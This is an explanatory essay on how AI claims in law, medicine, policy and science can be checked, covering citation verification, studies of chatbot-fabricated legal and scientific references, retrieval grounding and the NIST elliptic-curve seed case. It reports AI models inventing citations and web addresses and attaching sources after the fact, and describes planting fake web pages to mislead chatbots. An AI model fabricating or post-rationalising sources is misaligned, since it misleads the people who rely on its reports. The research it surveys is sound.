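# Ground truth for AI claims outside code and mathematics: what can be checked in law, medicine, policy and science

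## What ground truth means for claims that cannot be run or proved

Ground truth is whatever people accept as the correct answer when they check a claim, together with the process that establishes it. In remote sensing, a surveyor establishes it by visiting a field to confirm what an aerial photograph seems to show. Machine-learning researchers use the term for the answers against which they score a system. Some claims can be checked mechanically, by running a program or using a proof checker to verify each line of a proof. Most of what an AI system claims about law, medicine, public policy or natural science cannot be tested this way and has to be checked by other means.

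Suppose a town councillor asks an AI system whether to lower the speed limit on a residential road from 30 to 20 miles per hour, and gets this answer:

> A 2016 study found fewer injuries on roads where the speed limit fell to 20 miles per hour. Drivers on your road average 27. A lower limit will reduce injuries there. The council should adopt it.

The answer opens with a citation, which the councillor can check by looking for the study and, if it exists, reading whether it reports what the answer claims. A week of measurements from a roadside counter would roughly settle the claim about average speed. The claim about injuries is harder to check because it is causal. It compares the road under a lower limit with the same road under the old one, and the council can observe only one of the two. Similar roads that kept the old limit can stand in for the missing one, provided they really are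 similar. Measurements and comparisons cannot settle the recommendation alone, because two councillors who agree on every figure may still disagree about how much delay a prevented injury is worth.

The roadside counter is a reference standard, meaning the best available method of deciding the answer. People use such a standard as ground truth even though it may be wrong.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, that a single output usually contains claims subject to checks of very different strength, and that the best-checked claim tends to make the rest seem more credible. A councillor may be reassured to find the 2016 study in the journal, but finding it has no bearing on whether drivers average 27 miles per hour. Each claim therefore has to be checked separately.

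### Why programs and proofs are easy to check

A verifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects a claim. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) require a good verifier to have three properties. It must be sound, meaning that it accepts only true claims. Checking a claim must take far fewer resources than producing it. The verifier must also be robust under optimisation, meaning that a system trained to win its acceptance cannot regularly do so with false claims. Soundness does not require a verifier to accept every true claim, so one that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

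Arithmetic shows how comfortably a verifier can have all three. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, asked a Claude model whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a short program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781 and answered yes, which left a sceptic having to trust the model or its code. Pressed further, it produced a Pratt certificate, a short list of numbers from which anyone can confirm that a number is prime. Call the number N. The certificate gives the prime factors of N − 1, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a "witness" a = 46,305,020. The checker confirms two things:

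- a raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N;
- a raised to the power (N − 1)/p leaves some other remainder, for each p among 2, 3, 5 and 251.

Together these mean that the powers of a pass through N − 1 different remainders before they come back to 1. None of those remainders shares a factor with N. There are only N − 1 positive whole numbers below N, so the remainders include all of them, and N is prime. The model then wrote out the certificate and the theory behind it for Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so checking the proof doesn't require trusting the model.

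Even in code and mathematics, the guarantee is limited. Ding and colleagues note that a test establishes a program's behaviour only for the inputs it covers, and that a proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement captures the intended informal claim. The gap between the formal and informal claims hardly matters when the claim is that a number is prime, but it might matter a good deal when the claim is that software is secure.

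Bowers and Ludäscher then try the same approach on a legal question, whether a disability-rights tester who never meant to stay at a hotel has standing to sue over its booking website. An AI system extracted 40 arguments from four briefs in the case, along with 52 attack relations and 40 support relations, and wrote a script to check the result. The script confirmed that all 92 relations connect arguments that exist in the file. It could not check whether a competent lawyer would accept the reading of any precedent, and the system's own output included the caveat that legal accuracy "requires expert validation". As printed, the loop meant to confirm that the relations respect the order of filing contains no comparison, so the script prints its success message whatever the file contains.

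Outside mathematics, checking a claim can also take far more work than making it. An AI system can write "a lower limit will reduce injuries there" for a fraction of a cent, but the comparison that would test the sentence takes years of crash records. Bowers and Ludäscher observe that establishing a result is often easier than producing it, but this applies to producing a correct result, not just any claim. Robust checks are even rarer. Reddy M and Karmakar hold that human raters and AI judges both stop being sound once a system optimises against them hard enough.

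### Three meanings of "non-linguistic"

A language model learns from text and answers in text, so it is natural to want its claims checked against something outside language. That could mean three things. The ground truth might be *wordless*, meaning that it does not consist of words. It might be *independent of the speaker*, meaning that whoever makes the claim cannot change it by what they say. Or it might be *independent of all assertion*, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone says about the matter. Examples show that a ground truth can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

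When a thermometer shows 38.4 °C, the state of its sensor involves no words, apart from the number on the display. It doesn't depend on anyone's testimony, and a model can't change it by denying it. If a nurse then copies the number into a chart, the entry is a claim about the reading, and a copying error can make it false.

A pathology report is more like the chart entry than an instrument reading, because it is a pathologist's written assertion about a piece of tissue. It is still independent of an AI system that cites it, unless the same system drafted it.

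A town's census figure combines the answers households gave about themselves with the statistical office's estimates for those that did not reply. It therefore depends on many assertions, unlike the number of people who actually lived in the town on census day.

A statute is an unusual case because it consists entirely of words. It is still independent of the speaker, since a model that misquotes a statute doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on anyone's claim about how things are. When a legislature sets a speed limit at 20, it makes the limit 20 rather than reporting a limit that already existed.

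Independence of the speaker is the only one of the three properties that a check must have. A check that returns the model's own words only repeats the claim, even if those words come from a web page that the model wrote or a colleague who asked the same chatbot. Wordlessness is not required, because there is a fact about what the speed limit is even though the law sets it in words.

### Institutional facts

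The philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) offers an account of how words can create facts of this sort. Searle distinguishes brute facts, such as the snow and ice near the summit of Everest, from institutional facts, which exist only by human agreement, such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill or a person being a US citizen. An institutional fact is true because an institution with the power to make it true did so. It is still objective, and someone who takes the five-dollar bill for a fifty is mistaken.

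Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* gives the general form of institutional facts as "X counts as Y in context C". People create these facts through what Searle calls a declaration, an utterance that makes something the case by representing it as being the case. "The meeting is adjourned" is a declaration when the chair says it, and an enactment works in the same way. So if an AI system tells a councillor that the speed limit is 30, but the council's order lowered it to 20 last spring, the system is just as wrong as if it had misread a thermometer. A checker can find the error by reading the order, but a legal text supports a claim only if it is current, applies to the case and has the legal force claimed for it.

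Searle's account of money is a stronger example, because most money has no physical existence and a change in someone's bank balance is only a change to the bank's record. The record constitutes the balance rather than serving as evidence of it, so looking in the vault would not be a better check. Settling a customer's dispute over an entry means checking other records.

Philosophers disagree about what grounds institutional facts such as a speed limit. Searle grounds them in collective acceptance. *Institutional Externalism* argues instead that institutions characteristically defer to things outside people's shared intentions, such as laws, declarations and contracts. The externalist view is convenient for checkers because, on that view, the councillor can look up the limit in the traffic order rather than poll residents on what they believe it is. Searle could presumably agree with checking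 the order, because people may collectively accept a procedure without knowing its result.

Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that institutions amend their declarations in response to regulatory pressure, not because a description was inaccurate, so the categories institutions create tend to suit science badly. A traffic code that classes a road as "residential" may settle which speed limit applies, but it doesn't establish how many people live there. Similarly, the census figure can be wrong as a count of people, but the law uses it to allot seats in the US House of Representatives even when it is wrong.

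### A working test

Some checks compare a claim with the world itself, while others compare it only with existing records, including text, figures and pictures. If the world were different but every available record stayed the same, only the first kind of check would give a different result.

Suppose drivers now average 35 miles per hour, but the council's last survey recorded 27. Looking up the survey would still give 27, while measuring speeds with a traffic counter would give 35. The test applies to procedures, not objects, so asking whether a pathology report is itself ground truth doesn't help. Rereading the report gives the same diagnosis whatever the tissue is like, but re-examining the slide under a microscope may give a different one.

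The test only partly applies to institutional facts. A repeal is itself a text, so the law cannot change while every text in existence stays the same. But an amending order can easily exist and be missing from the checker's database, which is why the test includes the word "available".

Applied to the usual standards of correctness, the test gives a rough order, from matching texts to observing outcomes:

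| Standard | What the checker does | Different world, same texts: does the result change? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a source | Looks for the document and compares the quotation | No |
| Support | Reads the source and judges whether it gives adequate reason for the claim | No |
| Legal authority | Finds the text and establishes its force | No, though a change in the law brings a new text with it |
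| Official record | Looks up the entry | No, unless the office counts again |
| Expert judgement | Asks someone qualified | Only if the expert examines the thing itself and not just the file |
| Measurement | Applies an instrument or a laboratory test | Yes |
| Replication | Tests a published claim again with new data | Yes |
| Outcome | Waits to see what happens | Yes |

The recommendation to the council has no row of its own, because part of it is a judgement about what matters.

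Ding and colleagues rank checks differently, by their soundness and by how hard it is for the system under test to pass without being right. Their ranking has eight tiers, with proof assistants at the top, then executable tests, then physical instruments and simulators, then citation of sources, and a model's own judgement at the bottom. They place citation above human experts, whereas the working test puts the comparison of texts last. Both placements are defensible, because an automatic comparison of a quotation with its source is hard to fool but checks only what they call "the visible provenance of the claim".

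The test concerns what a check *could* detect, not how well it detects it, so the table is not a ranking by reliability. A week's count with calibrated equipment, written up two months ago, is better evidence of average speed than ten minutes with a hand-held device on a Sunday morning, even though the first is now a text and the second is a fresh measurement. Outcomes can also mislead. Suppose the road averaged one injury a year before the limit changed and had none the year after. If injuries occur independently, a year without any would happen about 37% of the time (e⁻¹) even if the new limit had no effect.

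Failing the test does not always count against a check. A proof assistant fails it outright, but this is harmless because whether 474,397,531 is prime does not depend on the state of the world. A check that fails the test can sometimes even settle a question of history.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and prove their identity to one another. Each curve came from a "seed", an arbitrary 20-byte number that a standard procedure scrambles and turns into part of the curve's definition. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation. This left room for suspicion that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve that only it could break.

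Neither testimony nor records established where the seeds for the FIPS 186-4 elliptic curves came from. The best account was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023. The security researcher Steve Weis filed a records request titled *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, and NIST replied in September 2019 that it had no responsive documents. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

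The NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase story, and that the model solved it in under thirty minutes. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the published numbers with a separate implementation. The seed for P-256, one of the most important curves, is the 1,842nd candidate after a start at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

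The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, each a possible starting time, and the deepest published seed in Valsorda's list is the 7,026th candidate from its starting time. Searching to that depth from every second gives about 4 × 10¹¹ candidates, out of roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 20-byte numbers. A seed with some other origin would appear among them by chance less than once in 10³⁶ tries, and the procedure reproduces ten published seeds.

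Strictly speaking, this check fails the working test, because with the published seeds drand48 gives the same matches whatever happened in 1997. But if the history had been different, the seeds would almost certainly have been different too. A text can carry evidence of the process that produced it, and when that evidence is this distinctive, comparing texts is enough. The check also has the three properties of a good verifier: anyone can repeat it easily, a false match is practically impossible, and nothing Claude writes can change the generator's output.

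The rerun shows where the seeds came from, but not whether someone picked the starting moments with an ulterior motive. Valsorda addresses that question by argument. Even with a free choice of any second in 1997 and 1998, and of any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, the NSA would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The attack that cryptographers had described as a possibility relied on 70 bits. A backdoor is therefore very implausible, though this conclusion is weaker than the one about drand48. The procedure also yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and none of the explanations that Valsorda and others tried accounts for the missing half.

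## Checking that a cited source exists and is quoted correctly

A citation can be wrong in several ways, and each needs its own check. American lawyers cite a court decision in this form: *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It refers to a 1993 decision of a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the passage that matters is on page 767. If a brief quotes that passage, four things have to be true:

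- *Existence*: a decision begins at 997 F.2d 762.
- *Identity*: that decision is *Aves v. Shah* and not another case.
- *Location*: the passage is on page 767.
- *Quotation*: the quoted words appear there exactly as given.

It is easy to forget to check that a citation leads to the source it names, because a made-up volume and page number can lead to a different, real source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision that begins at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a check that only looked up the numbers would have passed the citation.

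The same four checks apply to journal articles and web pages, though the tools differ. Many articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that the publisher registers along with the title, authors and date. Archives keep dated copies of web pages.

| Where the checker looks | Existence and identity | Location and quotation | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-law database | Look up the volume and page, then compare the case name | Search the text of the opinion | The database lacks the case or its page numbers |
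| DOI registry | Look up the DOI, then compare title, authors and year | Get the full text, since the registry has only the record | The work has no DOI, or software misread the reference |
| Live web address | Request the page, then see whether it is the one named | Search the page | The page has moved, or a paywall or block stops the checker |
| Archived copy | Look for a saved copy of the address | Search the copy, which shows the page as it was that day | The archive never saved the page |

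### Real sources that fail the check

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a citation was invented, because lookups also fail for real citations. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different case citations from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to draft with. Lookups in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, failed for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of these were reference numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription services.

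Page numbers are harder still, because they come from the commercial publishers' editions. About a fifth of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' test systems fetched had no page numbers or no usable text. Some failures were typos. One brief cited 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460, and another misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe".

A citation check should report "not found" separately from "fabricated". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this distinction. Of the 16,263 legal citations judged in the study, 9.37% were unverifiable, nearly a hundred times the share among academic citations. The fabrication rate for legal citations was fairly low, at 17.87% under neutral prompts, partly because unverifiable citations did not count as fabricated.

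### *Mata v. Avianca* and the count in courts

A fake source can also pass a check if the AI that invented it supplies the text used to check it. In the case that first brought the problem to wide attention, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose the dismissal of an injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions that deal with such errors, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

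Castel's ruling itself led to a fake case entering legal databases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The judge attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, as an appendix, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text and linked its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers, but until then a lawyer searching either service could have found *Varghese*. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision at the same volume and page, which is an identity error.

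Charlotin's database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October it listed 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026. With a few exceptions, the database includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. It therefore misses fakes that nobody caught, and some of its growth may come from courts checking more carefully.

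UNC Law Library notes that about 60% of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June involved people without a lawyer. They rarely have a Westlaw subscription. A Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a case takes "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free database, but Liu and colleagues point out that US courts can't assume checking is that easy.

Courts have begun adding this check to their rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A proposal in Texas goes further and would require whoever signs a filing to vouch for its quotations and its descriptions of what cases decided.

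### Whether newer models invent fewer citations

Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of ChatGPT, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. They took real filings that contained fake citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. They then looked up the resulting case citations, about 8,000 in all, in CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation counted as fabricated if it matched no real case or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

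GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder to get right, but that can't fully explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest fabrication rate.

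Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not go away as models improve, but later evidence is more encouraging. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and looked up every section they cited in a collection of the country's statutes. The best models almost never invented a section, even from memory, although GLM 5.3 Flash, a recent open model, did so in 14.9% of its citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero, and the models with high rates rarely or never used the tool. However, a statute book is far smaller than the body of US case law, so the same models might do worse on the 92 drafting prompts.

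Chatbots tested on the same day can differ greatly in how often they hallucinate references. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, put six questions about surgery to nine chatbots on a single day in August 2025 and examined 1,249 references. Five of the chatbots invented none, while Grok 3's hallucination rate was 34%. The study also counted irrelevant references as hallucinated, so the rates may include references that exist.

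### How well AI systems catch the errors

To find out whether AI can do the checking, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 legal excerpts. A thousand come from the pre-2022 appeal briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw. They used 390 of the excerpts as the test set.

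There are five types of error. The last, misrepresented content, goes beyond the four checks because it concerns whether a source supports the claim. The table shows what share of each type three models found when they had search tools.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Substituted a reference to an imaginary series of law reports | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
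| Case name mismatch | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the same opinion | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with near-synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered what the case decided | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The perfect scores in the first row probably overstate the models' ability. A system that has learned the names of the real law reports can reject "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" without a search, but it would need one to catch an invented case in a real series. The poor results on page numbers are due more to the free databases than to the models.

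With the search tools, a model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web. It kept a running note of which citations it had confirmed, rejected or left pending. In the next table, precision is the share of flagged passages that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong passages that the system flagged, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

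| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, with tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with tools | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

The F1 of 55.0% in the paper's abstract is GPT-5's score in the researchers' own system. The 68.8% in its conclusion is the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model. GPT-5 caught more of the errors, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms, compared with one in four for Claude Code. A lawyer with time to check every flag might still prefer GPT-5.

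Tools raised recall for all five models tested with and without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they also lowered precision so much that F1 fell. The test set contained 132 correct citations that could not be found on CourtListener, and Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and it confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, such as by finding another opinion that cited the same reference.

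About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. Most real briefs presumably have a lower error rate, so a larger share of any system's flags would be false alarms in those briefs.

### Invented web addresses

A web address that fails to load may be invented, or its page may have disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a program that requests each address and, if the request fails, searches for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the address is stale, meaning that the page once existed; otherwise it counts as invented. They did not count pages that returned the error code 403, which many sites send to automated visitors. When they opened such pages in a browser, 99.7% were live.

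Rao and colleagues applied this to roughly 23,000 addresses from ten commercial systems, all now superseded. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. They conclude that research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent more addresses than models that search once (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the research agents' 15,430 addresses. OpenAI's research agent invented only 3.5%, less than the average for the simpler systems, so the higher rate for research agents is due to Google's product.

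Four OpenAI models gave no stale addresses. Every dead address they gave was invented, which suggests that they were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the Wayback Machine never saved looks invented once it goes offline.

Their remedy, a small program called urlhealth, runs the same check while the model is still writing, so the model can replace bad addresses. On 435 questions, it cut the share of dead or invented addresses from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept repeating addresses the tool had already rejected and ended at 7.5%.

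Some of the improvement may have come from citing less. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question in a larger run without the tool and 11 with it. The tool could not establish whether 10% to 20% of addresses existed, mostly because of paywalls, blocks and timeouts. It tests only existence, so an address that opens will pass even if the page is about something else.

### Invented references in scientific papers

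Two audits from 2026 give very different figures for invented references in published science. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (a preprint server), 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (a server for social science and law). They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 across these three collections and a fourth.

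The other audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive in August 2025 alone. Differences in method, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) sets out, probably explain most of the gap. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if that identifier led to a different work and the title appeared in no major database. Its figure is therefore a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes references without identifiers, but anything other than fabrication that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate it.

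Their method can also miss fabricated references. It accepts a title that several papers in Google Scholar cite, even without a record of the work itself, so an invented reference that enough authors copied would pass as real. Both audits found that fabricated references became more common. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

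Existing review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, whose job does not include checking reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

Automatic checkers would catch more bad references, but they would also flag sound ones. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which had something wrong. RefChecker found 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. If it did equally well on 1,000 references from arXiv, of which about four would be invented, it would flag those four and around 500 sound ones. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, manual checking confirmed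 that 30 of 464 suspect references were clearly invented.

Conferences and preprint servers have nevertheless started to act against invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found such references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. The organisers of ACL 2026, the next in the series, found citations to non-existent work in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on rejecting such papers. *Nature* reported in 2026 that researchers who use invented references would face a ban from arXiv.

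In October arXiv also limited how much authors can submit. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators could not keep up. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still had 42,000 new papers that month.

### What a passed check proves

If a citation passes all four checks, the document exists, it is the one named, and the quoted words are on the page given. A lawyer or a councillor can then read it. The document may still be wrong or fail to support the claim, and whoever cited it may never have opened it. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

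## Checking that retrieved sources support a claim

An AI system that searches the web before it answers usually cites pages that exist, but someone has to read those pages to find out whether they support what it wrote.

### How retrieval grounding works

Retrieval grounding means having a model answer from documents that software fetches for the question, instead of from memory alone. Researchers also call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Chatbots with web search work this way, as do commercial legal research tools. There are usually five steps:

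1. *Query*: The system turns the question into search terms. If a councillor asks whether a 20 mph limit would reduce injuries, it might search for "20 mph limit injuries evaluation".
2. *Search*: A search engine looks for matches in its index, the stored record of the pages it has collected.
3. *Selection*: The system cuts the matching pages into passages and keeps the best few. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used passages of about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, and kept five.
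4. *Generation*: The model receives the question and the passages, and writes an answer.
5. *Attachment of citations*: The system marks each sentence with the passage it supposedly came from.

The model often receives only the selected passages of a source. If a report gives its main result on page 3 and the exceptions on page 40, the model may receive only page 3.

A system can add citations while it writes an answer or afterwards. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), adding them afterwards takes less computation but makes mismatches between the answer and its citations more likely.

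### Citation precision and citation recall

To score an answer, a checker splits it into claims and pairs each claim with the passages cited for it. The checker then judges whether the passages support the claim, partly support it, contradict it or don't address it. This approach goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021). Under that paper's standard, a source supports a claim if one could accurately put "according to this source" in front of the claim.

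Two numbers summarise the verdicts. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that are fully supported by their combined citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which made both measures standard.

Suppose an AI system uses three sources to answer the councillor: a neighbouring town's report on its 20 mph scheme (A), a parking survey (B) and a poll of residents (C).

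| Claim | Cites | What the sources contain | Verdict | Helpful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme lowered average speeds by 1 mph. | A | A gives this figure. | Supported | 1 of 1 |
| It covered 40 streets. | A, B | A gives this figure; B is only about parking. | Supported | 1 of 2 |
| Injuries fell by 30%. | A | Slight injuries fell by 30%; serious ones did not fall. | Partly supported | 1 of 1 |
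| Most residents wanted the scheme. | C | 58% opposed it. | Contradicted | 0 of 1 |
| The scheme paid for itself within a year. | A | A gives no costs. | Not addressed | 0 of 1 |

The citations fully support two of the five claims, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Three of the six citations help support a claim, so precision is 3/6, or 50%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 44%.

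The two numbers are best read together, because deleting the citation for the claim about costs would raise precision to 60% without making the claim any better supported. Precision also depends on how the scorer treats partial support. A strict scorer that gave no credit for the citation about injuries would put precision at 33%. ALCE's automatic scorer could not recognise partial support, and about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were relevant according to human labels, which can also contain errors.

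### Why support is not the same as truth

A source can fully support a false claim. If the neighbouring town miscounted its injuries, an answer that repeats the count accurately still gets full marks. A claim can also be true without support from the source. For example, the scheme may have paid for itself within a year, even though report A has no information on costs.

A source can support a claim even if the model did not use that source to produce it. The model may have answered from memory and then attached whichever passage seemed to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement.

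Wallat and colleagues devised a test for this, and Khan and Bhuyan repeated it with a control on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

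Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three question sets about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% in a set about other web pages. The model would have repeated its original answer without the added words, so the words caused the moves. Three research agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

A citation that moves so easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from. The test doesn't show that the other citations were faithful, because a model could also choose a source after writing the answer by matching its meaning rather than its words.

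This hardly matters to a reader who checks every citation, since the Ledger article supports the answer however the model arrived at it. It matters more on disputed questions, because a model that chooses an answer first and then looks for a source will often find one, whichever answer it chose.

### Wrong, outdated and planted sources

A search index includes mistakes and deliberate fabrications. In one experiment, researchers published information about bixonimania, a skin condition they had made up. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots might then have suggested it to people with sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the chatbots treated the disease as real although the information was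 obviously wrong. An answer that cited the researchers' material would pass a check for support, because the material does describe the disease.

Planting a source is easiest on a topic nobody else has written about. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that the page led ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to describe Germain as a talented hot dog eater, and that such a trick takes about 20 minutes.

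Chatbots seem to do better with well-known falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. One likely reason the chatbots did well is that journalists had already published rebuttals for them to find. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

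Some misleading sources are ordinary marketing. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, which all have links to stem cell treatment. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers.

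Sources also go out of date. An old web page may give a speed limit that the council has since lowered, and a scientific paper may stay in an index after its journal retracts it. Rao and colleagues found that 65% of the dead links that OpenAI's research agent cited had once led to real pages, which suggests that the agent was searching a partly outdated index.

### How often citations in research reports hold up

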